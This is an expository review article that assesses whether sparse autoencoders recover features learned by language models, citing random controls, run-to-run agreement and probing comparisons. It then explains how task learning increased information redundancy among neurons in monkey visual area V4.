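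In the two-neuron example, the output weights are (1, 0), so no component of them needs to involve v, and the method can switch off any earlier weights that compute v with no effect on the output. In small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew, including Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, the components matched those mechanisms. The method needed a lot of computing resources because each component was as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey reduced both problems later that year by splitting each weight matrix into much smaller pieces and training them so that randomly removing pieces not needed for a given input would preserve the network's output.

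## Tests of whether sparse dictionaries recover learned features

The argument based on Barlow's efficient coding is that a sparse dictionary trained on a network's activations recovers the features the network learned. Researchers can test this directly on artificial data whose features they know. For real networks, they don't know the features in advance, so they compare dictionaries with random controls, with one another and with simpler methods.

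### Known features in a crowded space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction. Features occurred independently, with an average of 20 per input. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, matching the true number of features and the average number per input, both of which are unknown for a real model.

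When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the number of active units per batch rather than per input, learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, although, like BatchTopK, they explained about two-thirds of the variance.

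In a second test, the most common features could appear in 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although explained variance was about 71 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all appearances, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data without representing the rest.

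This test is easier than language because its features are independent, but harder because they are more crowded. If every present feature has strength 1, a reading along the direction of an absent feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. For 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure is 0.26. TopK's success shows that the right directions can be learned even in the more crowded space, but not that the right latents fire. With interference of 0.45, an encoder that simply read along the true directions would give about 40 absent features a reading above 1 on a typical input.

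### Random parts in a trained dictionary

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls by holding part of an autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest. The first fixed the latents' directions. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8. The third fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what makes each latent fire.

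They trained these and an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active. Concept detection in the table is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent; chance accuracy is 0.5. The editing test changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether others, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

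| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also asked a language model to describe each latent based on texts that activated it, then to use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for the one with nearly fixed directions.

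These results are less damaging than they appear from the summary figures. Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained autoencoder with the best control on each measure, but no single control performs nearly as well as the autoencoder on every measure. Across several layers and models, the trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better at concept detection in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30.

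The directions in the nearly fixed control are also not entirely random, because training can still shape them. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training selects. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.31 to the selected direction, explained variance fell to 0.69, concept detection to 0.64 and editing to 0.68.

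Editing scores should be judged against a baseline of about 0.5, because they average success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others alone, and an edit that did nothing would succeed only at the second. One control on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance, yet scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder. The 0.55 for fixed directions in Gemma is a poor result because it is only slightly above this baseline, but the 0.73 for nearly fixed directions is well above it.

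High scores for interpretability and concept detection do not prove recovery. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. However, because TopK's random controls also scored well on real activations, they go further and infer that its success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. That does not follow, since a score that barely separates random dictionaries from trained ones cannot be used to judge whether a trained one is correct.

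### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

Another control randomises the network's weights but still trains the autoencoder as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some of the copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

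In many settings, particularly with larger models, latents from random networks were about as easy to describe as those from trained ones. Descriptions predicted the latents' activity at close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time the token occurred.

The last result may explain why random networks score well. A random network still gives the word "cat" a consistent starting vector, so the autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on "cat". This latent correctly describes the random network, but it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may preserve, or even increase, the sparse structure of language.

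Trained and random networks differed in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. Latents in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers, while those in random networks stayed specific to one or a few tokens in every layer.

A random network's score can be reached without any task learning, so the same score from a trained network is not evidence of learning. But dictionaries with the same average score can still differ, and the token measurements indicate that these did. The comparison also cannot show whether a particular latent in the trained network is a learned feature.

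In other comparisons, random networks have scored worse than trained ones, as expected if a score responds to learning. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so the sparse structure of the input may help an autoencoder less. Anthropic researchers had also found a clear difference in interpretability between trained and random one-layer language models, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest.

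### Agreement between training runs

If a sparse dictionary recovers a network's features, a second dictionary trained on the same data should recover mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two runs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

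By this standard, two runs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

After nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others, and this share fell slowly enough to suggest that some would never be matched. The disagreement would be harmless if each run found a different part of one long list of true features, but then most latents should recur in other runs as the number of runs grows. Many unmatched latents were nevertheless easy to describe. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be taken for a complete list of the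 features the model uses.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were enough to bring reconstruction and several other scores close to the reference in many settings, but the latents needed more data to stabilize.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
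|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B, use Paulo and Belrose's criterion, and may overstate the method's performance. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

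Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents that mattered most recurred less reliably across runs than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

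The cause was the first principal component, e, which can account for more than 90 per cent of the variance because transformers produce a few enormous activation values. One latent can reconstruct an activation of ae by pointing along e with activity a. Two latents can reconstruct it equally well by pointing along (e + u)/√2 and (e − u)/√2, each with activity a/√2, where u is any perpendicular direction. Their u components cancel. As long as a TopK autoencoder stays within its limit on active latents, its training objective doesn't favour one latent over two, or one choice of u over another, so different runs learn different latents. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves an uncancelled component along u, so that latent can seem very important even though its u component is arbitrary.

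An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, whose total activity is a, compared with √2a for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 per cent. Paulo and Belrose had also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more from run to run than TopK ones. In this case, a sparsity penalty on activity makes dictionaries more reproducible, but merely limiting the number of active latents does not.

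Most of the top 50 latents recurred when the researchers either removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, or excluded latents partly aligned with it from the ranking. Excluding the aligned latents also improved interventions. In Pythia-1.4B, latents picked from the corrected ranking switched a verb between "is" and "are" to match a changed subject in 32 per cent of cases, compared with none before the correction.

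Removing the direction did not stabilise whole dictionaries, which still shared only 44 to 68 per cent of their latents. Delisle and Tan cite work from June 2026 that makes this less worrying. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual latents often fail to recur across runs, but the subspaces they span mostly do recur, and the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Two runs may therefore find the same small region of activation space but divide it into different latents. Reproducibility also does not guarantee that a dictionary is correct, since one with feature absorption could recur in every run.

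### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Several groups have looked for "reasoning features", which are more abstract than first letters or verb agreement, by comparing latents' activity on worked solutions with their activity on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

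Researchers tested candidate reasoning features by first inserting a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent, which can be as ordinary as "wait" or "but", into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this was enough to activate 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote passages that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. No candidate met all the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

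Ma and colleagues explain how an L1 penalty could contribute to this result. In their model, a reasoning text produces a fixed cue along one direction and variation across many others, which represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. When the directions are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks each component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total variance of 1, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. If the variation is Gaussian and spread evenly over 100 directions, each component has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the code retains about 1 per cent of the variation's energy. If the variation lay along a single direction, the code would retain about 72 per cent.

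This calculation assumes a fixed dictionary, and the researchers offer it as motivation for their tests, not as a model of full training. The tests give good reason to distrust a label such as "reasoning" when it rests on a contrast between two sets of texts. They do not show that the dictionary missed a reasoning feature, because the language model may not have one. Reasoning could involve many variables, none active in every case, and a latent for "wait" could accurately record one variable that the model uses.

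### Directions that match and latents that stay silent

Most recovery tests compare a latent's decoder direction with a feature's direction, but the encoder determines when the latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked both in a small artificial model that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. A TopK autoencoder with four active latents matched all 22 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For two of those features, however, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present by itself.

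Both features belonged to pairs that the model had stored in opposite directions. The usual comparison ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so one latent counted as a near-perfect match for both members of a pair. Since a latent's activity cannot be negative, it fired for only one of them. Forcing the latent to a negative value raised the output for the other feature, so someone could use the latent to steer that feature but not to monitor it. Bal matched each feature only to its nearest latent, and another latent pointing the right way may have fired for the missed feature.

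The study's abstract gives a much larger figure, that up to 77 per cent of recovered features in a poorer autoencoder were causally inert. This refers to 17 of 22 nearest matches, most of which fell below the 0.90 standard and so had not been recovered. A rerun that counted only recovered features found that 3 of 18 were inert in the poorer autoencoder and again 2 of 22 in the better one.

Bal then tested 83 concepts on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using a looser matching threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents did not activate when its concept was present. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for production models, but the check takes little compute because it only requires running the encoder on examples of the concept.

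### Known concepts and unknown ones

Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in practical comparisons in 2025. Peng and colleagues describe two of the largest. In one, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the latents of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. The classifiers trained on latents did no better, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other.

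Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder on 500 concepts, using texts written to contain or lack them. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and simply asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at getting a model to bring a concept into its answers than raising the activity of one of the autoencoder's latents.

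Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples, and found that linear probes on the activations outperformed sparse autoencoders. The team announced that it would make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that latents are computed from the activations and so cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. A classifier trained directly on the activations could therefore outperform one trained on the latents, even if the dictionary were perfect. The tests with scarce and noisy labels are stronger evidence against the dictionaries. If a dictionary has a latent for happy tweets, a few examples should be enough to find it, while a classifier on the raw activations has thousands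 of weights to fit. The latents gave no advantage in these tests, which suggests that many of the concepts had no clean latent. The tests don't show whether the model had a single feature for those concepts.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all begin with a concept the researcher already has, whereas a dictionary's strength is finding unknown ones. Rajiv Movva and colleagues, for example, trained a dictionary on numerical representations of news headlines and selected the latents that predicted readers' engagement. Plain-language hypotheses based on these latents gave more statistically significant results than those from several other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig trained a dictionary on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that different language models assigned to those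 words. They found, among other things, that a 13-billion-parameter model handled archaic spellings in historical texts better than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

A researcher can check such findings against the headlines or the texts, so an unreliable latent does limited harm. Because this check doesn't involve the network, these successes provide little evidence about the features it learned. A latent can lead to a true statement about headlines without corresponding to any variable that the network uses.

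Studies of models' internal mechanisms provide more relevant evidence. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model that had written a line ending in "grab it" and then rhymed it with "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found that units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. In both this study and Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks, the dictionary supplied a good hypothesis, and the intervention provided the evidence for a learned feature.

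### Objective, optimisation and evaluation

Ghosh and colleagues prove that training runs on samples of different sizes will converge on the same dictionary if four conditions hold: the runs share an objective, the data are sufficient, training approaches the optimum, and the objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. For that dictionary to contain the network's features, it must also be the true one. Comparing the loss of the trained dictionary with that of the true dictionary often shows which condition has failed.

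If the true dictionary has a higher loss than the learned one, the problem is the objective, and better training will not help. This happens in absorption because of the sparsity penalty, and in hedging because of the reconstruction error. The reconstruction error is also the main reason rare features are neglected, since it weights each feature in proportion to how often it appears.

If the true dictionary has a lower loss than the learned one, training has failed. This probably explains BatchTopK's poor results on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. With a limit of 20 active latents, TopK explained 90 per cent of the variance, and its directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones. BatchTopK explained 80 per cent, with a similarity of 0.32. BatchTopK could have used TopK's dictionary, which was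 closer to the true one and gave better reconstructions, so its training probably reached a worse solution than its objective allowed.

Neither explanation fits when many dictionaries have the same loss. The latents that rebuild a dominant direction differ between TopK runs because different sets of latents can rebuild it with equal loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs in general to the many local optima of the training loss. These optima may account for much of the disagreement that remains after the dominant direction is removed, but nobody has measured how much.

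Evaluation can hide any of these failures. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. The autoencoders missed 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction, which the first figure alone would not have revealed.

Objectives of this kind cannot recover some features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. A network might still use them for different purposes, and an experimenter could then tell them apart by changing one direction at a time and observing the output.

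## Why redundancy grew in monkey visual cortex during learning

The counterargument to sparse dictionaries relies on the increase in task redundancy that Liu and colleagues found in monkeys' V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. Their measure counts only repeated information about the task. Several earlier studies, using other measures, found that learning makes neurons less correlated.

### Measuring what neurons share about a task

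A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. A small change in the image is therefore easy to detect only if it shifts the average response by a lot compared with this variation. For one neuron, the linear Fisher information is

J = (f′)²/σ²,

where f′ is the change in average response per unit of change in the stimulus, and σ² is the variance of the response when the stimulus stays the same. If we estimate the stimulus from the response, without bias, the variance of the estimate cannot be lower than 1/J. Doubling the information halves that limit.

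For a population, the formula becomes

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

Here f′ lists the change in every neuron's average response, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the variation in the neurons' responses. The matrix includes noise correlations, the tendency of two neurons to both respond more strongly than usual, or both more weakly, on the same presentations. "Linear" means that I measures only the information available from a weighted sum of the responses.

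Researchers shuffle the trials to isolate the effect of the correlations. They combine one neuron's response on one trial with another neuron's response on a different trial with the same stimulus. Each neuron keeps its average and variance, but the correlations disappear, so the Fisher information becomes the sum of the neurons' separate values. Task redundancy is the Fisher information in the shuffled responses minus that in the original responses.

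If two neurons each carry J units of information and prefer the same stimulus, the pair's actual information is 2J/(1 + ρ), where ρ is their noise correlation. If they prefer opposite stimuli, it is 2J/(1 − ρ).

| Pair of neurons | Information in each | Noise correlation | Shuffled | Actual | Task redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After learning | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
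| Opposite preferences | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

In this example, learning raises task redundancy from 0 to 1.5 and the information available from the pair from 2 to 2.5, so redundancy can grow without reducing usable information. If the two neurons have opposite preferences, a decoder can subtract one response from the other, which cancels the shared variation and strengthens the signal. The same noise correlation then makes the pair more informative than its members are separately.

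In larger populations, even weak correlations matter. For N neurons with the same preference and the same correlation between every pair, the actual information is

I = NJ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With J = 1 and ρ = 0.01, ten neurons carry 9.2 units of information, a hundred carry 50 and a thousand carry 91. The total cannot exceed 100, however many neurons are added. Correlations that cap the total in this way are called information-limiting. The variation they produce looks exactly like a change in the stimulus, so averaging over more neurons cannot remove it.

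### Two predictions about learning

Liu and colleagues tested two views of what visual areas do. In the classic view, vision runs mainly in one direction and turns the retinal image into a form from which later areas can easily read what matters for behaviour. On this view, learning might rewire the forward connections to remove redundancy that the task's images introduce, or it might train attention to suppress variation that neurons share. Either change should lower task redundancy. Their earlier conference abstract, *Task learning increases information redundancy of population responses in macaque V4* (2025), names efficient coding and redundancy reduction among the ideas that guide this view, citing Attneave and Barlow. But Barlow also expected that after the brain removes redundancy from a message, distributing the message would make it more redundant again.

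The alternative is generative inference, in which the brain uses an internal model of how causes in the world produce images to infer the causes of a particular image. A sensory neuron's activity then represents a belief, such as the probability that an edge of a certain orientation is present. This belief is a Bayesian posterior, which combines evidence from the image with prior expectations. Higher areas supply those expectations through feedback connections, which anatomists have found throughout the brain but whose role is still disputed.

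A laboratory task gives the brain new expectations to learn. In everyday vision, neurons that respond to different parts of a scene may represent information that is independent on average. In an orientation task, however, the whole stimulus has the same dominant orientation throughout, so evidence from one place or moment is also evidence about all the others. Once the brain has learned this, evidence that reaches one neuron should change the beliefs that other neurons represent.

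In a simple model of this sharing, two neurons respond to different halves of the stimulus, and each carries 1 unit of information with independent noise. After learning, each neuron adds a third of the other's original response to its own. This raises the information in each neuron to 1.6 units and their noise correlation to 0.6. The pair's shuffled information is now 3.2 units, but its actual information is still 2, because a decoder that reads both neurons could undo the mixing. A later area therefore gets 60 per cent more information than before if it reads only one neuron, but no more if it reads both.

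In the first two-neuron example, actual information rose from 2 to 2.5. Sharing between the two neurons alone could not have produced that increase, so some of the information would have to come from outside the pair, for instance from other neurons.

### Two monkeys and two tasks

Liu and colleagues trained two adult male rhesus macaques, called R and G, on two tasks each. In the cardinal task, the monkey had to distinguish orientations of 0° and 90°, and in the oblique task, 45° and 135°. In each trial, the monkey watched a patch of visual noise for 1.6 seconds (16 frames). It then looked at one of two targets to indicate the orientation, and received juice or water for a correct answer.

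Difficulty depended on coherence, a measure of how strongly the noise favoured one orientation. At 0 per cent, all orientations were equally strong, and at 100 per cent the patch was a regular grating. Early training sessions contained mostly high-coherence trials, and the researchers added harder ones as the animals improved.

Accuracy alone would therefore have been a poor measure of progress, so the researchers worked out from each session's choices how much weight the monkey gave to each orientation and each frame. They calculated a learning index by multiplying the weights' similarity to an ideal observer's by how well the stimulus explained the monkey's choices.

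A grid of 96 electrodes in V4 recorded an average of 34.2 units per session in monkey R and 82.8 in monkey G. A unit is either a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons whose signals could not be separated. The number of units varied from day to day, and task redundancy depends on how many are included. The researchers therefore chose a fixed sample size for each task and animal, between 17 and 55 units, and repeatedly drew random samples of that size.

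They also corrected for the limited number of trials. Two averages from a finite sample will differ slightly even if the neurons carry no information about the stimulus, and the uncorrected formula counts this difference as information. This error grows as the number of neurons approaches the number of trials. They used only trials with coherence below 20 per cent, because the formula assumes that average responses change in proportion to signal strength.

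### Redundancy rose as performance improved

Task redundancy was close to zero at the start of all four training periods and significantly higher late in each. Its correlation with the learning index across sessions was between 0.61 and 0.74. The table gives the rank correlation of three quantities with the learning index.

| Monkey and task | Sessions | Units per sample | Task redundancy | Actual information | Redundancy in passive viewing |
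|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, cardinal | 23 | 17 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| R, oblique | 14 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| G, oblique | 48 | 44 | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| G, cardinal | 38 | 55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

Shuffled information also rose with the learning index in all four cases, which means that the average unit became more informative. Actual information rose in three of them, so redundancy and usable information increased together, as in the first two-neuron example. In the fourth, monkey G's oblique training, the individual units gained information but the sample as a whole did not.

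To check whether redundancy had increased only because there was more information to share, Liu and colleagues calculated it as a percentage of shuffled information. This percentage rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. Its correlation with the learning index ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, though for monkey R's oblique task it narrowly missed statistical significance. Weak correlations between units can produce a large percentage. If 17 units were equally informative and had the same preference, a noise correlation of about 0.06 between every pair would make half of their information redundant.

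Average noise correlations did not follow the same pattern. They fell during monkey R's cardinal training, rose during monkey G's oblique training and showed no significant trend in the other two cases. The rise may be due to declining recording quality over a long training period.

Redundancy still increased after the researchers controlled for eye movements and when they analysed only single neurons. It generally also increased when they compared trials of the same coherence. When they analysed only multi-neuron clusters, the correlations for monkey R were weaker and not significant, perhaps because there were few clusters.

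### The same neurons without the task

At the end of most sessions, the monkeys viewed similar patterns for 400 milliseconds at a time without having to judge them. To keep the animals engaged, the researchers rewarded them for looking at a target that appeared afterwards in a random direction. With these viewing trials, the researchers could compare the same units on the same day with and without the task.

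In three of the four cases, redundancy during passive viewing had almost no relation to the learning index, and redundancy late in training was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing. The exception was monkey R's oblique task, in which redundancy also rose during passive viewing. The University of Rochester press release *Learning makes brain cells work together, not apart* stated that the effect "disappeared" when the animals only looked, which leaves out this exception.

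The comparison with passive viewing is one of the strongest parts of the study, because electrode drift or permanent changes to the forward connections from training should have increased redundancy during passive viewing too. The evidence is less complete for monkey R's cardinal task, since the researchers had no passive data from early in training. Passive viewing also provided fewer trials, so its estimates are less precise. Because the animals had no reason to attend to the orientation during passive viewing, the comparison shows that redundancy depended on engagement with the task, but not which signal produced it.

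### Redundancy within a single trial

Generative inference also predicts that redundancy will grow during a trial, because expectations from early frames should influence the neurons' responses to later ones. Liu and colleagues divided the 1.6 seconds into eight equal parts. Late in training, redundancy rose significantly across the eight parts in three of the four cases.

In monkey R's cardinal task, redundancy was already high in the first 200 milliseconds and showed no upward trend after that. Using 50-millisecond steps, the researchers found an increase over the first 450 milliseconds. They had suspected that the rise might happen earlier, but they chose the finer steps after the original analysis did not show it.

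Late in training, actual information rose less during a trial than the theory predicted, or even fell. Early in training, both actual and shuffled information had fallen steeply during a trial, presumably because neurons adapt to a continuing stimulus. Liu and colleagues suggest that sharing information from earlier frames partly made up for this loss. Their data fit this suggestion, but they had no independent measure of adaptation to test it.

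### A simulated population that loses information

To see what generative inference predicts for samples of different sizes, Liu and colleagues simulated 256 sensory neurons connected to a decision area. They used a model that Ralf Haefner, a member of the team, had published with two other researchers in 2016. The decision area forms a belief about the orientation from all the sensory neurons and sends it back to them as a prior. A single parameter sets the strength of this task-specific prior. At zero, the model performed at chance, and at the highest value it was nearly perfect on stimuli of moderate strength.

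As the prior became stronger, shuffled information and redundancy rose. The actual information in all 256 neurons fell, because a computation can lose information about the stimulus but cannot create it. But random samples of 8 or 32 neurons gained information, because each neuron now carried some information from neurons outside the sample. The smaller the sample, the larger the relative gain. A later area that receives input from only some of the sensory neurons would therefore benefit.

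The electrodes in the experiment also reached only a small fraction of V4, so the model correctly predicts that actual information in the sample should usually rise. The published summary reports that redundancy increased without a loss of information in the population, which is broadly correct for the recorded units. But the recordings cannot show whether V4 as a whole gained or lost information, and in the researchers' own model it would have lost some.

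The model may also explain why physiologists have often found single neurons that distinguish stimuli about as well as the whole animal does, although the animal could draw on many such neurons. If each neuron already carries much of the same information as the others, reading many more of them would help only a little. Late in training on the cardinal task, monkey R was right 75 per cent of the time at a coherence of 3.3 per cent, while a decoder with access only to the recorded units needed 4.5 per cent coherence to do as well. In monkey G's oblique task, the decoder outperformed the monkey, needing 11.8 per cent coherence compared with the monkey's 17.5.

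### How much the experiment establishes

The study had only two animals. The researchers implanted the electrodes after monkey R had learned the cardinal task and monkey G the oblique one, so the first training period recorded in each animal was not its first experience of that task. Monkey G had learned with the stimulus in the left half of the visual field, but its electrodes were in the left hemisphere, which receives signals from the right half. Its performance fell when the researchers moved the stimulus, so they changed the stimulus's size and position to help it recover. They left out two months of these sessions because the images were not consistent.

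Yet redundancy started near zero in these periods too, perhaps because what the animals had learned was tied to the location of the stimulus, as perceptual learning often is. Monkey R's oblique task and monkey G's cardinal task are better evidence about learning something new, and redundancy rose in both. But monkey R's oblique task had only 14 sessions, and it is the one case in which redundancy also rose during passive viewing. Only monkey G's cardinal task was new and also showed both a rise in actual information and a clear difference from passive viewing.

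Monkey G's oblique training is also unusual because the monkey seems to have looked mainly for the presence or absence of the 135° orientation, rather than weighing it against 45°. The simulation assumes the animal has learned exactly the task the experimenter intended, so its predictions fit this case less well.

Evidence was mixed for the prediction that, if feedback matches the task, redundancy should be greatest among the units that best distinguish the two orientations. Late in training, these units were the most redundant when the researchers identified them from the task data. When they identified them from passive viewing, the more and less sensitive halves of the population differed little. In the model, a 20° error in the learned orientation was enough to remove the difference between more and less sensitive neurons. Such an error is a reasonable explanation for the weaker result,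 since the monkeys' strategies were not perfect, but allowing for it makes the prediction harder to refute.

The experiment did not block feedback or any other connection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that horizontal connections within the visual cortex could spread information between neurons with similar preferences. They describe a 2023 model by Angus Chadwick and colleagues in which such recurrent connections increase redundancy in a mathematically similar way. Liu and colleagues prefer the feedback explanation because it more easily accounts for why redundancy depended on whether the monkeys were performing the task.

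Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for feedback in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*. They recorded from V4 while two monkeys learned to find a line of aligned bars hidden among randomly oriented ones. Over 15 days of training, the neurons' ability to distinguish the two patterns did not improve in the first 95 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, when signals from the eye dominate, but it improved steadily in the following 405 milliseconds. In one monkey, the improvement was about 60 per cent for neurons that preferred orientations near the line's and 55 per cent for the others, a difference that was not significant.

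Broad feedback would be expected to produce a late improvement across neurons with many different preferences. But late responses also include slow forward signals and local interactions, so timing alone cannot identify the improvement's source. Guo and colleagues also think that tasks such as simple orientation discrimination may depend more on local changes than their own task did. They measured how well a population distinguishes two patterns, which does not show how redundant its neurons are.

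Increased redundancy might also be useful in itself. Liu and colleagues regard it as a by-product of computing beliefs, but they accept that it might help later areas read the signal from almost any set of neurons, or help an animal learn faster. It might also make the inputs to a later neuron arrive at more consistent times. A post on the Thousand Brains forum took the result as some support for another theory of the cortex that the paper does not mention. The main finding, that redundancy increased, does not depend on which explanation is right.

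### Why other studies found less correlation

Two studies of V4 in 2018 reported that learning reduced noise correlations. In one, *Learning and attention reveal a general relationship between population activity and behavior*, Ni, Ruff and colleagues trained two monkeys to detect a change in the orientation of a striped patch. As the monkeys improved, the average noise correlation between pairs of units fell. They also tended to perform better in sessions with lower correlations. As in the 2026 study, the change occurred during the task and not during passive viewing, but it was in the opposite direction.

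The two results are compatible because average noise correlation and task redundancy are different quantities. Suppose there are 100 neurons, half of which prefer each of two orientations. Some of their noise is common to all of them, and a decoder that compares the two halves can cancel it. Another part raises the activity of one half while lowering that of the other, just as a real change in orientation would. Suppose learning reduces the common noise enough to lower the average correlation from 0.20 to 0.10, but also adds a little of the second kind, with a variance equal to 1 per cent of each neuron's private noise. Task redundancy then rises from −20 to 39 units. The average correlation barely reflects the added noise, which makes neurons in the same half more correlated and neurons in opposite halves less correlated, so the two changes nearly cancel.

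During monkey R's cardinal training, the average noise correlation fell as the learning index rose (rank correlation −0.68), while task redundancy rose with the index (rank correlation 0.74). Both results come from the same recordings, so a difference in animals or tasks cannot explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

Ni and colleagues knew that variation that resembles the signal is especially important in theory. They considered it impossible to determine whether the correlations in their data were of this kind, because that would take a very large number of neurons and even more trials. Liu and colleagues measured redundancy within samples of up to 55 units, where the correlations after learning happened to be strong enough to detect, but they did not solve the problem for V4 as a whole. Earlier studies of animals without a task had needed at least ten times as many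 neurons to find information-limiting correlations.

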